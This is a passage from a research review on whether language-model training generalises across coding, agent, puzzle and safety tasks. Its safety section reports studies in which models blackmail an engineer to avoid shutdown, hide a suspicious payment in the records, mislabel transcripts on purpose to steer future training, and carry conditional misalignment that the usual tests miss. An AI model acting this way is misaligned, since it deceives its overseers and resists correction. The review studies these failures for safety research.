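These experiments tested narrow training on models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Developers of the strongest models train them on many kinds of task, and successive models usually improve on many benchmarks at once. Model size may also matter. The 7B and 32B versions of SWE-agent-LM were tuned on the same kind of data, but only the 7B version lost the ability to answer in another format.

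Shibaev and colleagues also ran several leading models from 2025 on the Django tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 88.0% on generation, 76.6% on completion and 78.3% on repair, and GPT-5 scored 84.7%, 78.0% and 79.7%. Both outscored every open model on each task, including the models trained on that task. So a model with a high SWE-bench score isn't necessarily weak at other coding. But without scores from before and after a given stage of training, we can't tell how much practice at fixing reported bugs contributed to these scores.

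Even among strong models, performance on one coding task can poorly predict performance on another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.4% on generation, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but only 61.0% on repair, almost 19 points behind GPT-5.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent is a model that works through a scaffold. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. The environment is the program that carries out the actions and returns the results. To measure transfer between environments, researchers can train an agent in one and test it in others, where the subject, the available actions and the form of the feedback may all be new.

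Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with five text environments. The agent must buy a product that fits a description in WebShop, answer questions using a search engine in SearchQA, make Minecraft items in TextCraft, do household tasks in ALFWorld, and move around a grid of rooms and handle objects in BabyAI. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights by RL in one environment at a time. The table shows the changes for the 7B model, in points.

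| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

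Training the 3B model on WebShop also raised its score there much more than its average elsewhere, by 72.6 points compared with 6.3. Across all five training environments, the 3B model gained 51 points in the environment it was trained on and 3.3 elsewhere, while the 7B model gained 41 and 3.4. Each test set has between 90 and 400 tasks, so many of the small changes could be due to chance.

One of the larger gains came from training on SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, about a third of what direct training on WebShop achieved. A plausible cause is that the model learned to write better search queries. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the starting model pastes the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained model searches for the important details. Training on WebShop added only 2.1 points on SearchQA, a seventh of the gain from direct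 training. The researchers blame the weak transfer on strict rules and sparse feedback in SearchQA and ALFWorld. For example, ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens."

TextCraft and BabyAI scores rose after training on any of the other environments, at both model sizes. Perhaps the agents learned habits that help in almost any environment, such as giving one valid action at a time. A control model trained only to give valid actions would show how much of the gain comes from that habit.

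#### Why training on BabyAI did harm

BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the 7B model came to rely on this list and then struggled in environments without one.

The results only partly support this. The average loss of 3.2 points comes from WebShop, where the model's score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Its scores on the other three environments rose by 1.8 points on average. The 3B model, trained the same way, improved on WebShop from 15.3% to 28.4%.

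The researchers also trained the 7B model in one environment and then another. Training on BabyAI second again lowered the WebShop score, from 38.3% to 23.0% when TextCraft came first and from 34.3% to 25.7% when ALFWorld did. But a model trained on WebShop and then BabyAI still scored 86.4% on WebShop, as high as before the BabyAI training. If BabyAI had taught the model to need a list everywhere, this score should have fallen too. Training on BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly.

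The second round of training generally did little damage to performance in the environment trained first. In one of the worse cases, training on BabyAI after ALFWorld lowered the ALFWorld score from 92.0% to 85.6%. Models were more likely to lose skills they had only picked up indirectly.

#### Losses in most other environments

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The models gained 20 to 61 points in the environments they were trained on, but 16 of the 18 scores in other environments were lower than the starting model's.

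The two studies overlap, and disagree most, on how training on ALFWorld affects WebShop scores, which rose by 6 to 7 points in Xi and colleagues' experiment and fell by 8 or 19 points in Liu and colleagues'. The studies used different models, but how Liu and colleagues prepared theirs probably matters more. Llama originally scored close to zero on WebShop and SciWorld, which left no room for a loss, so Liu and colleagues made two new starting checkpoints, one with 20 steps of RL on WebShop and the other with SFT on examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. This means that many of the later losses came from a model forgetting what it had just learned, and that WebShop wasn't really held out.

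Sokoban is the better test, because neither preparation included it. Starting from the first checkpoint, training on ALFWorld or WebShop changed the Sokoban score little, from 12.5% to 14.0% and 12.8% respectively. Starting from the second, training on the other three environments lowered it from 14.1% to between 9.0% and 12.0%. The SFT seems to have made the model less likely to forget the environments it covered and more likely to forget Sokoban.

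Liu and colleagues then found that training on Sokoban and SciWorld did the least harm, although Sokoban is the least realistic of the four environments. Both give the agent fairly long descriptions of the current state and require many steps. Four environments are too few to establish a cause, so the researchers lengthened the descriptions in half of the training attempts by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall. The average score in other environments improved in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.3 points. (Some of the percentage gains they print are larger than their scores imply.) This is good evidence that the added text helped, but it may have done so by teaching the agent to ignore distractions, not because longer descriptions are better in themselves.

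Removing written reasoning also lowered the average score in other environments in six of seven training runs. The most extreme case was a model trained on ALFWorld from the second checkpoint. It scored 30.5% on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without, although it learned ALFWorld almost as well either way.

### Visual puzzles and games

*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents 179 environments in which the agent sees the task as a picture. In the main transfer experiment, the researchers trained a model by RL on one of six categories of puzzle at a time. They kept two environments from each category for testing, so even the scores within a category come from environments the model did not train on. The table gives the changes in score, in points.

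| Trained on | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting score* | *3.6* | *31.6* | *5.3* | *1.2* | *36.7* | *7.5* |
| Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
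| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Training on one category raised the score on another in 25 of 30 comparisons. The average change was 3.8 points, compared with 6.7 within a category, so much more seems to carry over here than between the text environments. But more than three quarters of the gain across categories came from two targets, cognition (such as mentally rotating a cube) and logic. Logic scores rose by 6 to 10 points whatever the model had trained on, and training on puzzles or algorithms raised them slightly more than training on logic did. This looks like the effect of something all the categories teach, perhaps how to state an answer. We can't learn much from the graph problems, since even direct training raised that score by only 0.1 points.

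Meng and colleagues conclude that training on a category with varied skills transfers broadly, while narrow training can hurt. They measure breadth by adding up all the gains from training on a category, which puts cognition first with 33.1. But half of that total is cognition's gain on itself. If only gains on other categories count, cognition drops to fifth with 16.4, and algorithms come first with 27.8. This count is a little unfair to cognition, because it excludes gains on cognition itself, which was the easiest category to improve. Geometry comes last either way, so the evidence that narrow training can hurt is stronger than the evidence for cognition as a source of broad transfer.

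In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model separately on each of four games that take many moves, then tested it on the other three. Scores rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The largest gains were in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The model scored 0.3 before training, and training on any of the other games raised that to between 26 and 45. Such a low starting score in a simple game suggests that the model had trouble giving valid moves, which practice in any game could correct. The one drop was in the number puzzle 2048, after training on FrozenLake.

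### New combinations and longer tasks

Real work often involves several services at once, such as when an agent has to reserve a restaurant that fits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) generated training tasks of this kind in *CrossEnv* by linking simulated services and making their data consistent. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, first by SFT on single-service tasks and then by RL on tasks with more and more services.

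The transfer test used pairs of services that were individually familiar to the models but had never been used together in training. The 8B model's success rate rose by 16 points on these new pairs and by 28 on familiar ones. For the 4B model, the gains were 24 and 30 points, and for the 1.7B model, 5.3 and 6.7. At every size, more than half of the improvement carried over to the new pairs. These test tasks were closer to the training tasks than those in the other agent experiments, because only the combination of services was new.

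Although no training task needed more than 14 tool calls, the 4B and 8B models also improved on tasks that needed 16 to 18 calls and on tasks that needed 24 to 28. The smallest model got worse on the longer tasks late in training. These scores measure the share of checks a model passed, so a model could improve without completing more tasks.

On four benchmarks from other groups, the 8B model gained between 0.8 and 9.2 points. The largest gain, from 14.4% to 23.6%, was on Claw-Eval, a set of general assistant tasks. To test whether the combined tasks caused the gains, Yu and colleagues used RL to train a control on single-service tasks, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. In this comparison, the model trained on combined tasks scored 20.0% on Claw-Eval and the control scored 15.4%. On DeepPlanning, a test of shopping under constraints, they scored 7.5% and 6.7% respectively, a difference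 of one task out of 120.

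## Safety evaluations: training on scenarios like the test

If training on a coding benchmark fails to carry over, users soon notice that the model does their work badly. A safety test is different, because people run it to detect behaviour they hope never to see in use. If a developer trains the model on scenarios like those in the test, the model may stop failing the test but still have the tendency that caused the failures, which the test would no longer reveal.

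### The blackmail test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this problem after publishing a test in 2025. The test puts a model, working as an agent, in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something harmful. In one scenario, the model handles emails and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which gives it the means to blackmail him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so at all.

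*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, describes how the researchers tried to remove this behaviour. They experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the test, so their pre-training data couldn't have included anything about it. The main measure was the share of runs in which a model misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

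The researchers trace the misbehaviour to the safety training for the Claude 4 models, which was nearly all chat without tools. Good behaviour in chat didn't carry over to work with tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in fiction often do. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

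### Training on similar dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the test. They had the model respond, kept about 10,000 responses in which it did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned it on them. Next they added a prompt instruction that made the model discuss its values and ethics in its answer. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to give such answers without it.

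| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

The first result is surprisingly poor for training that so closely resembles the test. One possible reason is that Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test runs, so it may have learned little from its own good answers.

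Training on similar dilemmas improved the results in the later rows, but it did not improve results by as much on an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues had kept out of training, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. They regard such training as risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Anthropic's released models fit this account. Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

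### Training on advice to users

In the last row of the table, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding human oversight. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much the automatic defences should do without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes. Claude declines to choose a limit, says that the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their approval.

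Sonnet 4 did as well on the test after training on 3 million tokens of this advice as it did after training on 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of the audit than the models trained on the dilemmas. What it learned carried over from chat to tool use, and from other people's choices to its own.

However, the advice was related to the test. To generate it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and act. The training data therefore differed from the test in form but dealt with the same fault. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same test, so the best score may be partly luck, and the audit is better evidence of transfer.

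#### Reasons, quality or variety

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of the behaviour alone. The fall from 15% to 3% supports this, because both sets of answers dealt with the same kind of dilemma and showed the model behaving well. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since they got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 examples.

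But the answers differed in more than their reasons, because the most effective instruction also told the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The resulting answers may have worked better because they expressed a better policy, whether or not they explained it.

Another experiment suggests that the quality of the answers mattered. Claude wrote each piece of advice in two stages. It first drafted an answer with a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution, then rewrote the draft to fit the relevant section of the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly less than with no training. Skipping the step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

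The drafts also gave advice about ethical dilemmas, and presumably many of them included reasons. Giving reasons was therefore not enough, and most of the difference came from something the rewriting improved. That may have been the quality of the reasoning, which would fit the researchers' explanation, or the quality of the advice itself. A tester could separate these by rewriting the answers with equal care but keeping only the recommendation, then comparing the two versions.

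More varied training data also has some effect. The researchers added more varied instructions and tool descriptions to chat exercises in refusing harmful requests, although the tools were no use for the requests. Scores on the blackmail test then improved slightly faster during RL. But variety can't explain the result for rewriting, because rewriting changed the answers but not the questions.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on data that contained no model answers, only documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, so they aren't comparable with the 22% above. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and models that began with this kind of training kept their lead through later RL. This is good evidence that training can carry over from material very unlike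 the test. It doesn't show why, since a story conveys a character's reasons, actions and temperament together. The researchers say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

All these experiments used older Claude models and Anthropic's own audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently and that the methods may work less well as models become more capable.

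### A fault that the usual questions miss

An audit can show that a model still misbehaves outside the test, but not what training did to the original fault. To study this, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, created a fault and then tried to train it away. They created it with examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. Earlier research had found that a model trained on such code also misbehaves on unrelated subjects, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

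They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual test questions for this fault, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", both on their own and with an instruction to write the answer as text in Python code. The table gives the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Usual questions (%) | Same questions, answered in Python form (%) |
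|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

A tester who asked only the usual questions would have found almost nothing wrong. Training on good conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, didn't fully remove the fault either. Even after 10,000 good examples, models that answered the usual questions acceptably could still misbehave when the prompt resembled the insecure code.

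A prompt's subject matter could also bring out hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

The usual questions look more like the good conversations than like the insecure code, which may be why good behaviour carried over to them first. In that respect, the experiment resembles training on cases like the test. But the researchers introduced the fault deliberately, using much more insecure code than a developer would knowingly allow. The good examples also reduced misbehaviour on prompts that resembled the code, so they did more than hide it. The results show that a model can still have a fault when a test detects none, but not how often this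 happens in released models.

### New scenarios for newer models

Newer Claude models no longer fail the blackmail test, so Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other scenarios in which Claude models and other companies' models misbehave. In one, a company founder asks an agent to tidy up files in a way that hides a suspicious payment. Claude Opus 4.6 altered the records in 8 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 17.

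In another experiment, Opus 4.8 had to judge whether an AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the AI had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train future models against such refusals, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that the other label would have this effect, it was wrong only 3.3% of the time. The transcripts were the same, so the model was evidently choosing labels for their consequences. With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", it gave the correct label 92.2% of the time, even when that label would discourage refusals.

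These results are good evidence that a perfect score on the blackmail test doesn't make a model safe in other situations. It is hard to judge from them how much the training helped, because they don't include the same models before that training. Lynch and colleagues also searched deliberately for failures and warn against using the rates to rank models. They chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance.

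The models often justified the wrong labels on ethical grounds, such as protecting future models from learning to help with surveillance. This is also a problem for training on reasons, because it shows that a model can reason about values and still deceive the people relying on its answer. Training that encourages such reasoning might even make deception more likely. A tester could check this by also giving the labelling task to the model before that training.

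Safety scores can also be poor predictors of what a model will learn later. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) studied models that could earn rewards during RL by behaving harmfully, and found that most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would learn to do so. The exception was a measure of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but it was predictive only where the harmful behaviour was itself close to sycophancy. Larger and more capable models were safer in one environment but more harmful in another.

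Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that training meant to make models behave well often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey wrote this seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so their methods do not seem to have solved the problem in general.

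### Fixes that carried over

Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that AI agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model, and used its scores on several safety benchmarks to improve their methods. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the researchers had held out, in automated audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

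The held-out benchmarks differed from the training benchmarks in one of three ways. For power-seeking, the researchers held out some of the text games in a collection. For invented facts, they used a dataset from another domain. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, they changed the format to agent tasks.

In each case, they chose a held-out benchmark that tests the same mechanism as the training benchmarks, where a mechanism is the way a misbehaviour arises. They argue that one kind of misbehaviour can have several mechanisms, and that a fix for one may not work for another. In their audits, they also looked for the same mechanism in new scenarios. Their audits were therefore closer to the training than Anthropic's broader audit was to the blackmail dilemmas, which may partly explain why their results look better. A developer who reports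 that safety training has transferred should specify which mechanism it was meant to change and how the new scenarios differ from those in training.

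## What scores across many models say about shared capability

Most of the training experiments found gains that shrank or disappeared on other tasks. But comparisons of finished models show that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on many. If this is because the benchmarks all require the same capability, training that improves that capability on one benchmark should also help on the others.

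### How closely benchmarks agree

The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a change of subject made little difference.

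A model's scores on a few benchmarks can roughly predict its scores on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible scores were available, so they built a program to estimate the rest. In their strictest test, the program predicted the scores of 27 newer models from older models' scores and five known scores for each newer model. Half of its predictions were within 4.8 points of the actual scores.

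Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, correlate strongly with scores on contest mathematics. Yet the checkpoints tuned for SWE-bench showed no clear gain even on contest programming. The two results are compatible because a correlation across models doesn't show what training does to a single model.

### How one number can account for most scores

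Suppose four models take three benchmarks, with these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 45 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| *Average* | *45* | *55* | *65* | *55* |

We can estimate each score in the table from the model's average and the benchmark's difficulty. The average mathematics score is 10 points below the overall average of 55, so we predict a model's mathematics score by subtracting 10 from its own average. We make no adjustment for coding and add 10 for science. The predictions are exact in eight of the twelve cells and off by 5 points in the other four, which belong to models B and C. One number per model, its average, accounts for 94% of the variation between models.

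Principal component analysis is a more careful way to do the same thing. It weights the benchmarks so that a single number, the first component, accounts for as much of the variation as possible. The second component then accounts for as much as possible of what is left. In this table, it would separate B, which is relatively good at mathematics, from C, which is relatively good at coding.

Real scores have a similar structure. According to *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The corresponding factor in human test scores, which psychologists call g, for general intelligence, typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

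These percentages depend heavily on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Epoch AI's analysis covers a wider range of tasks, including games, video and computer use, and its first component accounts for only about half of the variation.

### Newer and larger models

Benchmarks agree partly because almost all of them rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, whatever they measure. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, so models that scored above the line on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

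Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a decline. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's larger and more recent collection, two numbers per model still account for over 90% of the variation on benchmarks that the models share.

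Model size has a similar effect to release date. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the average rank correlation between 19 reasoning tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after subtracting the score predicted from each model's size. The thesis argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for size.

The thesis's results only partly support this. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that all the factors explained together. The thesis then added model size and rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom. This produced two large factors instead, accounting for 41% and 36%. But rescaling the scores without adding size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have removed the dominant factor. Researchers can therefore find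 one general ability or several in the same scores, depending on their statistical method.

### One ability or many kinds of training

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work, and the scores still rise together.

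AI systems trained on a single task have differed in how well their abilities carry over to other tasks. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of web text, outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

The invented table could come from either world. Model D's developer may have spent more than A's on general training, or may have bought more practice material for mathematics, coding and science separately. To find out which, someone would have to train model A on coding alone. Its mathematics and science scores would rise above 30 and 50 in the deep world, but wouldn't change in the contingent world. The table doesn't include that model, and adding a hundred more finished models wouldn't help if every developer had trained on all three subjects.

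Psychologists have had a similar dispute about g, and Krakauer describes two theories that explain it without a single underlying ability. According to sampling theory, each test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. According to mutualism, separate abilities strengthen one another as a person develops. Applied to models, sampling theory would predict transfer only between tasks that use the same processes, much like Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements, while mutualism would allow transfer beyond those tasks. Both would produce a general factor, so a developer who finds one can't infer from it how far the effects of training will reach.

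#### The second component

Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. A model scores high on this component if it does well on computer-use and agentic tasks but relatively badly on video questions and very hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

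Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, and the component is only borderline statistically significant. The method also forces part of the pattern, because when the first component has positive weights on every benchmark, any later component must have both positive and negative weights. A high Claudiness score therefore means that a model is worse at mathematics than its general level would suggest, which doesn't imply that training on agent tasks made it worse at mathematics or even failed to help.

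#### An unusual benchmark as a test

Epoch AI proposes testing models on an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, then checking whether the scores correlate with the general component of scores on other benchmarks. They should correlate if that component reflects a general ability that helps with any task. If it instead reflects developers training for each of the tasks tested, a model's general score should be a poor guide to its result on the new benchmark, because no developer would have trained for that task.

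Outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks that leading models do badly on also get more attention, which could make failures to generalise look more common than they are.

Even a clear correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks would not show whether training on one benchmark improves performance on other tasks. The correlation could arise because larger models with more pre-training are better at unfamiliar tasks, even if later training for particular benchmarks has no effect outside them. It may also be that pre-training improves many abilities at once and later training improves a few.

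The difference matters for predicting progress. Epoch AI expects models to keep improving on many tasks even in the contingent world, as long as developers can pay for data and computing power. But developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, with little help from generalisation.

### Choosing training tasks with evaluations in mind

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, describes how developers could unintentionally create a contingent world. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he tries to explain why models did so well on difficult evaluations and still made basic mistakes. For example, a model fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second but brings back the first.

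Developers pre-train on nearly all the text they can get, but for RL they have to choose which tasks to build. Sutskever says that companies have teams producing new training environments, and that these teams probably take inspiration from the evaluations because they want the model to look good at release. If models also generalise poorly, high scores on those evaluations will overstate how well they do other work.

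Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first. Chollet makes a similar point about chess, that we can infer general ability from a person's skill only if we know how they acquired it.

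This is an informed guess about the companies' methods, not a measurement, and Sutskever also suggests another possible cause, that RL makes models too narrowly focused. If the guess is right, it would explain why scores on many benchmarks rise together, since a company that builds environments for all of them will raise its scores on all of them. The correlations would then be useless as evidence of transfer. Testing the guess requires a way to separate the effect of a model's practice for a benchmark from whatever else makes the model good.

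### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models lost their lead on MMLU and GSM8K after every model had the same practice. They call the preparation that models receive beforehand "training on the test task". It includes adding questions and answers to the pre-training data, or choosing a mixture of that data because it raises benchmark scores.

The researchers also recreated the newer models' lead using only older models. Those trained for the benchmarks scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 higher on GSM8K than those that weren't, after adjusting for the computing power used in pre-training. When both groups then received this training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

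Before the models had equal practice on test-like material, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 scored higher than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little such material, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, models from all three families scored about the same for a given amount of pre-training computation.

Part of this practice was in the multiple-choice format, as the researchers' experiment with rewritten benchmarks suggested. When they scored MMLU by the probability a model gave the text of each answer, instead of asking it to pick a letter, the newer models' lead fell to less than 1 point. Skill at multiple choice carries over between benchmarks. Practice on questions from other multiple-choice datasets also removed an 11-point lead on the multiple-choice version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

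Training some models for benchmarks more than others could raise or lower the correlations between scores. If developers have trained newer models for every benchmark, those models' scores all rise together, which creates a general factor. If one developer has trained its models for mathematics and another for science, the benchmarks will rank their models differently, which hides a general factor.

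#### Rankings after equal fine-tuning

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the overall effect with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks of language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on each benchmark's training set and scored it on that benchmark's test set, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. To compare the rankings on two benchmarks, they used Kendall's tau:

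tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Without the fine-tuning, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time, ignoring ties. With it, the average tau rose to 0.76, or about 88% agreement. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. One of the largest increases was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

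The first component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. Equalising practice should have weakened the correlations if shared practice were their main cause, but they became stronger. So for these models, unequal practice had mostly been obscuring a general factor, which counts against the simplest form of the contingent explanation.

The result may not apply to the strongest current models, though, because the 61 models had at most 14 billion weights and most of the benchmarks were older multiple-choice tests. The largest model also had 200 times as many weights as the smallest, and the first component rose with the amount of pre-training computation. A large model will probably learn almost any of these tasks better than a tiny one. Comparing models of equal size and pre-training would show how much agreement remains without that advantage.

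#### A shared potential to learn

Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model can do after preparing for a task, which they call "model potential". The model that learns one task best is likely to learn another well too, so a developer can use this measure to choose a model to fine-tune.

However, the experiment doesn't test whether learning one task improves another. It fine-tuned each copy on one benchmark and tested it only on that benchmark. A student may learn both Spanish and chess faster than their classmates without the Spanish lessons improving their chess. Testing each fine-tuned copy on the other 23 benchmarks would produce a transfer matrix for all 61 models without further training.

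One of their results does suggest broad transfer, but from pre-training. They measured how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in the training data. Among base models, the ranking on this text before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78). Among models already trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51. Pre-training teaches models to predict text, and getting better at this may prepare them to learn many other tasks. Size could again explain part of the agreement among base models, because larger models may both predict text better and learn faster.

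### Predicting one field from another

Correlations can also be stronger in one direction than the other if researchers look at how models solve problems as well as at their scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of models solving easy problems can predict success on hard ones. A language model judge reads two transcripts in which different models solve the same problem correctly, and decides which model is more capable. The researchers use many of these decisions to estimate each model's ability on problems that were still hard for the best earlier models.

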